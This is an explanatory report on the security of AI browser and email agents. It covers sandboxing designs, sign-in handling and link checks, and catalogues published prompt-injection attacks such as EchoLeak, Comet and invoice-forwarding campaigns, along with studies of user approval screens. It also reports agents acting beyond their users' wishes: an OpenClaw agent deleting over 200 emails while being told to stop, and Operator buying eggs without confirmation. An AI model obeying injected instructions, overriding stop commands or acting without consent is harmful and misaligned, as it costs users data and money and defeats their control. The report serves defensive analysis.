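Chrome divides those sites into ones the agent may only read and ones where it may also click and type. For example, an agent shopping for shoes might be allowed to read several review sites but place an order only at the shop its user named. If the agent tries to use another site, a separate component decides whether that site is relevant. This component doesn't read untrusted web content, so instructions on a hostile page can't reach it directly.

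These limits should make it difficult for a hostile review page to send the agent to the user's bank. They also make it less likely that information from one site will end up on an unrelated one. However, the agent may have to abandon a task if Chrome wrongly classifies a site as irrelevant. The limits also offer little protection when the attack and its target are on the same site. For example, an agent answering messages in a web mailbox has to read and type there, so a hostile email reaches it on a site where it is already allowed to act.

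Chrome's second model, the User Alignment Critic, is meant to help with such cases. It compares each action the main model proposes with the user's goal and can veto the action. The critic receives a description of the action but not the unfiltered web page. This follows the principle behind the dual LLM pattern, that a model can't follow instructions that aren't in its input.

The critic's limited view also makes some of its decisions harder. It should be able to reject a bank transfer proposed during a search for shoes, but if the user has asked the agent to pay a bill, the critic may not have enough information to tell the right account number from an attacker's. Showing it the bill would help it check the number but would also expose it to anything the attacker had written there.

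### Separate accounts for agents

In late 2025, Microsoft began previewing a Windows feature that gives an agent its own account, without administrator rights, and a desktop session separate from the user's. Windows can then limit the agent with the same permissions it has long used to protect one user's files from another, and can distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

The user can give the agent access to common folders such as Documents and Downloads while keeping it out of other parts of their profile. This is better than giving it access to everything, but many people keep their tax returns and medical letters in those folders. A separate account may also take more work to set up, because it starts without the user's settings and sign-ins. Once the user signs the agent in to their mailbox, the mail provider treats the agent's requests as the user's, even if the agent has its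 own Windows account.

OpenAI is trying to solve this second problem for employers. At the launch of dots, it previewed specialist agents that each have their own identity and login details and do one defined job. It had tested them internally on tasks such as procurement and invoice processing. An agent like this could have access to the invoicing system but not to any employee's mailbox, so an attacker who hijacked it would gain much less.

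OpenAI's staff also use ordinary dots. When someone reports a bug in the company's Slack, the dots start investigating immediately. This is evidence that always-on agents can be useful at a technology company, but OpenAI's staff can set up narrow access and have experts nearby when something goes wrong. Customers begin with pilots in which OpenAI's engineers help define each specialist agent's responsibilities. People at home don't have that help, and few shops let a customer create a second login with fewer permissions for a program to use.

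### Signing in without showing the model a password

Connectors are a partial solution because the agent doesn't need the user's password. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, ChatGPT's connected applications use OAuth, a common standard for granting limited access. The service issues an access token that carries only the permissions the user agreed to, so a token for reading a calendar can't be used to send email.

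Such limits are only as precise as the permissions the service offers. If a mail provider has a single permission for sending mail, a token that lets an agent reply to the user's sister also lets it email an attacker.

Websites without connectors are harder, and OpenAI gradually expanded what its agents could do on them during 2026. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer, and ChatGPT operates it for the user. In July, it worked only on public pages and stopped if a site asked for a login or payment, according to an early version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. OpenAI added sign-ins in August, and on 2 December it let dots use saved logins.

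The current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes how a sign-in works:

1. The agent reaches a supported sign-in page and pauses.
2. A separate model checks the request, and the place where the login details will go, for signs of phishing.
3. The user sees the website's address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live page.
4. The user enters their username and password in a secure form, which sends them directly to the remote browser. The agent's model doesn't see them, and ChatGPT doesn't store them.
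5. The agent continues its task in the signed-in session.

With a saved login, the user doesn't have to type anything. A dot can use ChatGPT's own password manager, the one on the user's phone, or 1Password, a separate product. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *1Password Lets AI Agents Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* that, by October, 1Password was offering agents a way to log in without exposing passwords. Xcelcor explains that a dot's owner chooses the login in 1Password, checks the website's address and approves it. Saved logins therefore give the user a chance to spot a false site when the agent first signs in.

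### One approval, many visits

The agent can usually return to the site without asking for the login again. After a sign-in, a website normally gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user on later visits. According to OpenAI's help page, the sign-in lasts for future tasks "until it expires". Xcelcor found the same rule in OpenAI's guidance for dots. A user who approves a login to check one delivery may therefore give the agent access to that shop for weeks, depending on how long the shop keeps people signed in.

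Notebookcheck, a technology site, points out that such a cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor, such as a code sent to the user's phone. Hiding the password is still worthwhile, because a hijacked agent can't reveal a password it never saw, so the attacker can't try it on the user's other accounts. But the agent can misuse the account while the session lasts.

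Xcelcor reports that during a session, users have to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, and that OpenAI designed dots to ask before a payment or booking. Users can also end a session by clearing the site's data in the cloud browser's settings. Much private information, such as old orders and messages, remains available without a takeover or a request for approval.

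A stricter design would end the session after every task. The Frontier Model Forum calls this adaptive least privilege, in which the agent gets each permission only when a task requires it and loses it immediately afterwards. The group acknowledges that this fits poorly with recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from new email. An always-on agent would be much less useful if the user had to approve the same login every morning.

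Even the existing sign-ins can be awkward. Voorhees tried them the day after OpenAI introduced them in August and reports in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* that he couldn't get them to work at all in Safari on his Mac. Some websites blocked the login, and the browser sometimes froze when he had to take over. He did better on an iPhone, although one site made him complete several tests to prove he was human. Once he had signed in, the agent collected and analysed the data he wanted. This was one person's experience with a new feature, and OpenAI may have fixed some of these problems. It can't fix all of them alone, because each website's operator decides whether to admit automated browsers.

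OpenAI recommends using a connected application instead of the browser when either can do the job. Anthropic goes further on a help page for Cowork, strongly advising against using its browser tools to manage sensitive information or take actions involving it. That advice rules out many of the tasks people would want an agent with access to their accounts to do.

### Checking whether a link carries private data

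A web address can carry information as well as a destination, and the ShadowLeak attack used this to get personal details out of a mailbox. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check against this kind of leak. OpenAI later called the check Safe Url.

OpenAI first considered letting agents open links only to well-known websites. This would have missed some attacks, because many reputable sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere. It would also have produced frequent warnings about harmless but little-known sites, and people who see many false alarms learn to click through them. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the website's reputation:

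1. A crawler, a program that explores the public web much as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to load a page or an image automatically, software looks for the exact address in that record.
3. If the address is there, the agent can load it.
4. If it is not, the system tells the agent to try another website or shows the user a warning. The warning explains that the link may contain information from the conversation and displays the address.

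The check works because an address that was already public independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain a secret from it. In the ShadowLeak example, the crawler would almost certainly never have seen the attacker's address with that user's details attached. The system could therefore have stopped the agent from opening it automatically, without recognising the email as an attack or the details as private.

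This protection causes little disruption when an agent reads news articles or product reviews, because a crawler can find most of them. It is more disruptive in personal tasks, which often involve legitimate addresses made for one person, such as a parcel-tracking link. The software can't verify these from a public record, so the agent has to find another source or the user has to judge the link. A user who has just asked about a parcel may well approve a link if the warning mentions a parcel.

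OpenAI promises only that the check helps prevent quiet leaks through the web address itself. A page with a public address can still contain false information or hostile instructions. An agent can also leak data by typing it into a form on a public page or sending an email. If a dot tries to email the same personal details to an attacker, the link check has no web address to examine, so stopping the message depends on auto-review, the mail connector's permissions or the user.

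## Flaws and incidents reported in released products

Since 2025, researchers have hijacked AI assistants and browser agents from Microsoft, Google, Perplexity, OpenAI and others. The companies have fixed several of the flaws the researchers used. By 2026, criminals were also planting instructions for agents in emails and web pages. There is very little evidence that real users have lost money or data because a personal agent was hijacked. The clearest cases of harm come from agents that made mistakes without any attacker involved.

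### Four grades of evidence

News reports often describe very different events as "hacks". It helps to sort them into four grades:

- **Demonstration:** researchers made a product misbehave under conditions they set up themselves.
- **Confirmed and patched flaw:** the maker accepted that the product was vulnerable and changed it.
- **Attack in the wild:** someone with bad intentions made a real attempt, whether or not it worked.
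- **Harm to a user:** a real person lost data, money or something else they cared about.

These grades measure what someone has established about a flaw, not how bad it was. A patched flaw may have exposed a company's entire mailbox even if no criminal ever found it, and an attack in the wild may be too clumsy to fool any agent.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. On 11 June 2025, the security startup Aim Security disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak. The attack needed only one email, and the victim didn't have to click on anything. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Copilot read the email, followed its instructions and pulled sensitive data out of internal files. Copilot also hid where the instructions had come from,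 so the user couldn't trace what had happened.

According to *EchoLeak*, a page from the company research team Aim Labs, the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the whole chat history and any documents Copilot had fetched from the organisation's Microsoft services. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 on a standard scale.

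EchoLeak was a confirmed and patched flaw. Aim found it in January, and Microsoft tried a fix in April but discovered further problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair. He blamed the delay partly on the flaw's novelty, because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, describes how the attack got past Microsoft's existing prompt injection filter and controls on outgoing data.

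Microsoft said that no customers were affected and that nobody had exploited the flaw. Microsoft runs the service and is best placed to look for traces of an attack, but outsiders can't check its conclusion. Aim accepts the statement but says Copilot's default settings had very likely left most customers' organisations at risk until the fix.

Aim also sells protection against similar attacks, and recommends it on its page about the flaw. Gruss told Goldman he would be "terrified" to be deploying agents. Microsoft's fix is good evidence that the flaw was real, but Gruss's view of how worried other companies should be deserves more caution.

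### Gemini and Comet in August 2025

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), by Nassi, Cohen and Yair, describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistant. The attacker controlled an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. The attack began when the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about their emails, meetings or files.

In these tests, Gemini deleted calendar events, leaked emails and meeting details, revealed the user's location and started streaming video of them. It also opened the windows and switched on the boiler in an apartment. Android Authority counted 14 scenarios across Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant. The scenarios show that the possible damage depends on everything a user has connected, including devices unrelated to email.

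The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risk. The rating reflects their judgement of how likely and how serious each threat was, so it can't be compared with an attack success rate. The researchers told Google in February 2025, and Google deployed defences designed for these attacks. With those defences in place, they lowered their ratings to between very low and medium. The attacks therefore count as confirmed and patched flaws. DIGIT reported that, according to Google's security team, nobody had seen such attacks in the wild.

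In the same month, Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib of Brave published an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser. When the user asked Comet to summarise a public web page containing a comment controlled by the attacker, Comet went to the user's signed-in mailbox and read a one-time login code. It then posted the code and the user's email address where the attacker could see them and use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

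One-time codes normally protect people whose passwords have leaked, but they don't help much if an agent can read them and pass them on. Perplexity accepted Brave's report and changed Comet, but after publishing, Brave found that the fix was incomplete. Brave makes a competing browser, so it had a reason to look for faults in Comet and publicise them.

### Email assistants and OpenClaw in early 2026

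Superhuman is an email application with a built-in AI assistant. In January 2026, researchers showed that an attacker who controlled one email could exploit a request to summarise recent mail. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) reports that the assistant sent the attacker content from dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones. Superhuman treated the report as a high priority and fixed the flaw.

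The ShadowLeak demonstration had extracted only a name and an address, but the Superhuman attack took much more sensitive material in bulk. It also exploited one of the most common requests people make of an email assistant.

OpenClaw poses a different problem because users install it themselves and decide what it can access. Sublime Security, which sells email protection, wrote that OpenClaw gained millions of users within a year, with broad permissions over email, files and the computer's command line. It also wrote that researchers had found malicious use and vulnerable "skills", add-ons that give the agent new abilities. The malicious use counts as real-world attacks, but Sublime doesn't say how much there was or who was harmed.

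*Email Triage Without Getting Hacked*, a tutorial for OpenClaw users, describes an attack demonstrated by Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. The attacker used one normal-looking email to instruct an agent that sorted a user's incoming mail to connect itself to a new messaging account. Such a connection could be worse than a single leak, since the attacker might use it to keep sending instructions after the user had deleted the email. The evidence is a second-hand account of a demonstration.

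### What keeps websites apart in an ordinary browser

A browser agent can also undo the protection of the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing another site's content. If a bank and a malicious site are open in neighbouring tabs, the policy keeps the malicious site from reading the account balance. It also applies within a single page. Many pages contain frames, which are areas filled with another site's content, such as an advertisement, and the browser keeps the frame and the page around it from reading each other.

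An agent may be able to read both a malicious site and another site. If the malicious site can give the agent instructions, the agent can copy information from one site to the other, and the browser will treat the copying as the user's action.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes demonstrations of this kind of data theft and of attacks that confuse one signed-in session with another. The security firm recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. It did not name the products because their makers had declined coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw and the product's maker agree on when to publish. Readers therefore can't tell which browsers were affected or whether anyone fixed the flaws.

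### The University of Washington's study of seven browsers

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington investigated what would still protect a user after a prompt injection had succeeded. They tested agentic browsers on a Mac in late January and early February 2026, using the latest stable version of each, and they name every product they tested.

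The researchers built simple websites on two separate domains, filled them with facts about an invented person called Alice, such as which animals she likes, and questioned each agent by hand. If a page on one site mentioned cats and a frame from the other site mentioned another animal, the agent's summary would show whether it had read both. Other tests checked whether the agent could see other tabs, read what the user had typed, type into a page, or remember earlier sites.

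The table gives the results that matter most for an attack. OpenAI's Atlas appears twice because it behaved differently in Agent Mode, where it can operate web pages, than in its ordinary mode.

| Product | Read a frame from another site | Typed into a page at the user's request | Typed what the page told it to | Read a password shown as dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | No | No | No |
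| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if signed in |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | No |

Four products (Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet) could both read content from another site and type into pages, the two abilities an attacker would need to steal data this way. Chrome had both abilities even though Google had announced in December 2025 that it would limit the agent to websites relevant to its task.

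To test whether agents followed a page's instructions, the researchers asked each agent to do what the page said, without trying to deceive it. Gemini, Claude and Comet refused. This is weak evidence of security because the researchers were not trying to write good attacks, though Claude's and Comet's makers could fairly count the refusals as a success for their training.

The researchers completed a theft against only one product, Atlas in Agent Mode. In one version, a malicious page stole the content of a frame inside it. In the other, a malicious frame stole content from the page around it. The second version is more worrying because a private page may well contain an advertisement, while frames from other sites seldom hold secrets. The University of Washington compared the attack to an advertisement on an email site taking information from the user's emails. This was a demonstration,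 and the stolen data came from the researchers' own test pages.

They also identified two dangers but did not build complete attacks for them. An agent that can be made to steal data from another site can probably be made to act there too, for example by submitting a form in the user's name. Claude for Chrome concerned them most because it was the only agent that would run its own code inside a page, including in a frame from a different site. They showed that it could do this when the user asked, but they had no working prompt injection to trigger it.

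The other danger was false information in an agent's memory. Atlas, Gemini and Comet sometimes used facts from earlier sites when answering questions about later ones. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed seven animals that Alice liked, drawing on different pages and conversations. If one of those pages had been a fake bank site, the agent might later have given the user a fraudster's phone number, even without a prompt injection.

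Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every maker more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, while Anthropic and Perplexity had not replied by publication. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a complete prompt injection attack. Its standard was evidently stricter than that of the researchers, who call their attack on Atlas a full proof of concept. The paper lists Mozilla's Firefox among the makers that had not replied, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner write on their website that Firefox also declined the report.

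The study's results don't always show whether an agent was unable to do something or refused to do it. The difference matters because a better attack may overcome a refusal but can't give an agent an ability it lacks. Firefox is a clear case of inability because its agent received only the text of the main page, and only after the user pressed a button to summarise it. This makes Firefox's agent much safer than Atlas's but also much less useful.

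Microsoft helped fund the work through gifts, and its Edge browser was among the more restrictive products tested. But the researchers reported a weakness in Edge, the only browser whose agent freely read several tabs from different sites at once. They published their test sites so that others can repeat the experiments.

Their paper recommends avoiding agentic browsers for now. The website advises only caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome. Both recommendations are based on versions from early 2026, and these products change quickly. For example, Chrome's agent gained the ability to type into pages during the study.

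### Browser and email findings from July to October 2026

In July, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes one by Manifold Security against Claude for Chrome. An attacker who controlled another extension in the same browser could make Claude run one of nine built-in tasks and read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had turned on the "Act without asking" setting, because Claude would then read the data silently.

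Unlike the email attacks, this demonstration exploited a weakness in ordinary software around the model, so training the model to resist hostile text would not have fixed it. Anthropic's published attack success rates for Claude don't cover such flaws, so a browser agent can score very well on prompt injection tests and still be open to hijacking.

On 5 August, Zenity presented a new type of flaw it calls Intent Collision at the Black Hat security conference. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reported that Zenity had compromised Claude in Chrome, Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. The agent only had to visit a web page that the attacker controlled. These findings are demonstrations. Some makers declined to issue a patch, which could mean either that they considered the attack unrealistic or that they had no good fix. Zenity blames the design of these browsers, which give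 up the separation between websites to let an agent work across them. The University of Washington's results support that diagnosis for four of the five products. The exception is Edge, whose agent read several tabs but couldn't act on pages when the university tested it.

In September, researchers published another demonstration of an attack through browser extensions, this one called BragJack. It affected the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome, according to *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026). An attacker has to get the victim to install a malicious extension, which is harder than sending an email. Such an extension can often read web pages without the agent, so the added danger depends on what the agent can reach that the extension can't.

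Manus is a general-purpose agent that carries out tasks on its own. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in October, in *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, that researchers at Salt Labs had found a way around its safeguards. The attacker again needed to control only one email. The "potentially disastrous consequences" in the article's headline are what could happen, and the finding is a demonstration of a flaw.

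None of these findings concerns OpenAI's dots or Meta's Muse, which had been available for only about three months by December 2026. Aim's researchers needed roughly three months to work out how Copilot functioned before they could attack it, so a lack of published flaws in products this new is weak evidence that they are secure.

### Attacks in the wild

Criminals have started to write text for AI systems to read, but most of them seem to be targeting security software. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026), written in June by researchers at Sublime, reports that almost all the prompt injections they saw in real emails were meant to make an AI security tool treat a malicious message as harmless. If such an attack works, a phishing email reaches someone's inbox, but the attacker still has to fool the person who reads it.

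Wescott, a researcher, told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" distinct examples of this tactic in a single week but had not seen it work.

Attempts to make agents spend money are rarer but better documented than in 2025. In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint published ten examples of prompt injection found in the wild. PowerDMARC, an email security company, reports that some of the examples targeted software developers' tools or tried to steal access keys, and that one told agents that could make payments to send $5,000 through PayPal.

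*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security company Zscaler found websites that tried to make visiting agents pay in cryptocurrency. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's international incident database, describes two active campaigns that caused agents to make unauthorised payments and led to financial losses. If this were right, it would be the most important case, because it would be a real attack that harmed users.

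The claim that an agent paid is doubtful because the database labels the summary as AI-generated, and the summary names no victim or sum. Zscaler's discovery of the malicious pages is evidence that someone tried to steal money through agents, but not that an agent paid. Until someone documents a payment, the case should be classified as an attack in the wild rather than a harm.

Mascellino (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, that Barracuda, another security company, had found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and their AI assistants.

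Sublime then observed a more specific campaign on 22 October. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists the company's report on it, dated 26 October, and Trent (2026) gives a detailed account in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*. The emails contained invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. They went mostly to financial controllers, seemed to have the backing of the recipient's chief executive or co-founder, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire.

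A person reading one of these emails would have seen ordinary invoice fraud. The email also instructed any agent handling the mailbox to forward the invoice to what looked like the company's own accounts department. If the agent obeyed, the false invoice would arrive from a colleague's address, and staff might be less suspicious of it. The agent only had to forward an email, which its real user might well ask it to do, and didn't have to pay anything or leak any data. A rule that allowed messages only to colleagues would not have blocked the request.

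Sublime tested the email on several AI models. Some never mentioned the instruction, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the attack and advised reporting it. The campaign was an attack in the wild, but it caused no known harm. Sublime's tests include no example of a model forwarding the invoice, and Trent doesn't report that any recipient's agent did.

The public evidence on these campaigns therefore doesn't establish that any personal agent has followed a real criminal's instructions, or show how common the attacks are. The researchers counted ten injections and a few dozen emails but didn't say how many pages or messages they examined, so readers can't estimate how often an agent browsing for its user would encounter a hostile page.

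### Damage without an attacker

Agents have also harmed users by mistake, and these cases are easier to confirm because the user notices and has no reason to hide them. In early 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to tidy an overfull inbox. It deleted more than 200 emails and carried on while she told it to stop. Yue reported the incident herself and attributed it to the agent losing track of her most recent instructions, a known limitation of language models in long tasks.

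Limiting the agent's access could have saved those emails. An agent that can sort and archive mail but can't delete it can do most of the same tidying, and its mistakes are easier to undo. Defences against prompt injection would not have helped, because the emails contained no attack. Yue's experience shows that expertise offers limited protection, since she knew far more about how agents fail than a typical user.

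Agents have also made purchases without the user's consent. In February 2025, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for about $31, including fees and a tip, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before placing orders. The loss was small but still a harm, and the same failure would have cost much more with a plane ticket.

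Other accidental harms are hard for users to see. Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices* covers an academic study of eight browser agents released or updated in 2025, including ChatGPT agent, Comet and Claude for Chrome. The researchers examined how the agents handled unsafe sites, cross-site tracking and privacy dialogs, and whether they disclosed personal data. Someone who would always refuse tracking cookies may never learn that an agent accepted them on their behalf. The study was a controlled test, so it demonstrates a risk but doesn't measure how many people are affected.

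### Who reports flaws, and who doesn't

Companies that sell protection, including Aim, Zenity, Sublime, Barracuda and Zscaler, found or publicised much of the evidence on attacks, and they benefit when customers worry about agents. This interest affects which flaws get a memorable name and a conference talk, and encourages the companies to describe the worst possible outcome. They also have little reason to announce tests that find no flaws. Their findings can still be accurate, and Microsoft changed its product in response to Aim's.

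Flaws also stay out of public view for other reasons. Trail of Bits withheld product names after makers declined to cooperate. A maker that finds a flaw itself can fix it without telling anyone, especially when the agent runs on the maker's servers and users have no update to install. Criminals who find a working attack have a strong incentive to keep it secret.

People may not know that an agent has leaked their data. In both the EchoLeak and ShadowLeak attacks, the user would have had no obvious sign of the theft. If a fraudster used details from a stolen email to impersonate someone's bank three months later, the victim would probably report the phone call, but neither they nor the police would have any reason to connect it with an agent that once summarised a mailbox. The small number of known harms could therefore mean that almost no attacks have succeeded, or that many have succeeded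 and nobody has traced them.

The number of published flaws is also a poor way to compare products. Claude for Chrome and Comet each appear in several 2026 findings, while Firefox's agent appears in only one. Firefox's agent is probably safer because it can do much less, but researchers also have more to gain from breaking a powerful, well-known product.

To estimate an ordinary user's risk from any of these reports, someone would need to know how many tasks agents carry out, how often they meet hostile content and how often they obey it. Makers that run their agents in the cloud already know the number of tasks, and they could count how often their monitors stop an agent or a user reports an unauthorised action. Those figures would miss thefts that neither the monitor nor the user noticed. To find these, an investigator would need a record of what the agent read and did next.

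## What users see and approve before an agent acts

Several protections in current products rely on the user to make the final decision. OpenAI's link check may prompt the user before opening an unfamiliar address, and designs like CaMeL prompt the user when no policy determines whether an action is allowed. These prompts protect only users who understand them and are prepared to refuse. In one 2026 experiment, people who saw an ordinary approval request allowed 55% of the harmful actions an agent proposed. Giving people fuller information cut this to 24%, but each decision took about twice as long.

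### What a request has to tell the user

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A note from one supplier, controlled by an attacker, makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user trusts the auditor, the agent has permission to send files, and the file's name is unremarkable. Only someone who knew what was in the report could tell that sending it would break the user's instructions.

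An approval request therefore has to identify the data the agent would send, as well as the action and the recipient. Hossain and colleagues argue that these details should come from software that records what the agent is about to do. The agent's own description isn't enough, because a hijacked agent may describe its action falsely.

The user also needs to know what the action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

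When an agent asks a user to approve a purchase, it should show the full cost. OpenAI's Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including fees and a tip, so showing only the price of the eggs would have misled its user.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action. A user can quickly approve archiving an email because it is easy to reverse, but needs to take more care before letting an agent send one.

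Finally, the user should be able to see what prompted the action. Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting the user's original instructions so that people don't have to judge the action from memory. This matters more with an always-on agent, whose user may have set the task weeks earlier. It would also help to show whether the idea came from the user, the agent or something the agent read. For example, users would be more suspicious of "Pay this invoice, as requested in your supplier's email?" than of "Pay invoice?".

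### Four screens for the same decision

Hossain and colleagues tested some of these ideas on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
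|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the auditor example, the last screen showed, just above the buttons, that the attachment came from the raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The screen did not mark this as a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare it with the instructions.

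Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the benefit of arranging those facts better is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The screen had no advantage when the harm depended on a chain of steps, where each group approved 7 of 30 harmful requests.

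The volunteers knew their job was to judge requests, and half of those requests were harmful. Real users see far fewer harmful ones. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and people kept refusing at the rates in the last row, then for every 1,000 requests they would wrongly refuse about 142 legitimate ones and have a 76% chance of stopping the harmful one. Few people would tolerate that many wrong refusals for long. Most would probably start approving more requests, including harmful ones.

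### Approval settings in current products

Owners of OpenAI's dots can set different rules for different actions. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the owner chooses what a dot can do on its own, and can review its work or pause it at any time. Owners can also use Custom Rules to set preferences for when a dot may act. Xcelcor recommends that owners check which websites the dot may open before approving its first login.

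Dots ask for approval before a payment or booking, and owners have to take over for a transfer or a password change. A takeover is a stronger safeguard than an approval request because the agent can't complete the action after a careless click. It still can't protect an owner who enters an account number copied from a fraudulent invoice.

OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent was stricter about money. OpenAI trained it to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. In OpenAI's tests, though, the agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 98% for the newest version of Operator.

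OpenAI also measured how often ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation when it should have. The agent asked 91% of the time overall, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of faults in the test. The rate was between 99.9% and 100% for payments, changes to who can open a document, and high-stakes messages.

These figures come from tests of the agent's ordinary mistakes. OpenAI had trained the model to ask for confirmation, so an attack that fooled the model might also have made it skip the request. Operator's egg purchase shows that such training can fail even without an attacker. A separate program that holds back every payment until the user responds doesn't have this weakness.

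ChatGPT agent had another safeguard, Watch Mode, which paused it on sensitive sites such as email and banking whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. An always-on agent can't work under that rule, because people use it to get things done while they are away. Owners of dots therefore have to make more decisions in advance.

Muse has a simpler email setting, which lets it either only read mail or also send it to anyone. Under a plan Google announced in December 2025, the agent in Chrome needs the user's approval before it opens a banking or medical site, signs in with a saved password or completes a purchase. Gemini Spark is a separate product and may require approval at different points.

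In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried the permission settings of five commercial agents in May and June 2026, before Muse and dots existed. They found that makers tended towards one of two extremes. Some agents interrupted the user constantly, while others relied on an automatic reviewer that the user could not see into and had little control over. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that its permission settings covered, and they found no way to give consent in advance. In its agent mode, they found no way to set rules for the remote browser.

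Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research proposals for user-controlled permissions. They looked for proposals that required little effort from the user, defined rules precisely, and enforced them with ordinary code instead of another AI model. No proposal fully achieved all three. Commercial agents did let users change their minds later, which few of the proposals allowed.

In a workplace, the person using an agent may not control its settings. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that actions which change something need human approval by default, but that the agent's builder can alter this requirement.

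### Do people notice when an agent has turned against them?

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with the help of an agent that the researchers had compromised. The nine scenarios covered work such as hiring, healthcare, software development and travel planning. In one, an attacker's note in a job applicant's CV biased the agent's advice about whom to hire. In another, an email hijacked a mail assistant, which stole information and then deleted the evidence. The researchers presented each scenario as ordinary work so that participants would not be looking for an attack.

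Only 8.6% of participants noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. People did much better in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where even those with the least informative screen refused 45% of harmful requests. The tasks differed in many ways, but the participants' goals probably explain much of the gap. Hossain's volunteers were there to judge an agent's actions, while Li's participants wanted to finish a job. Someone using a personal agent at home is more like Li's participants.

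IT experts were often more susceptible to attacks than other participants, apparently because they concentrated on whether the agent's process looked right and paid less attention to the content. People who habitually questioned the agent and relied on their own judgement noticed attacks more often.

In the same study, security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because the warnings made it look as if someone was taking care of security. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the work and let people check the facts quickly, and a general reminder that agents can make mistakes does neither.

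### Approving a plan or checking the result

A product can ask users to approve a whole plan before the agent starts, instead of prompting them at every step. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The agent wrote a plan for an everyday task, such as planning a trip or exchanging currency, and users could edit the plan. The agent then turned the plan into actions, which users could supervise one at a time.

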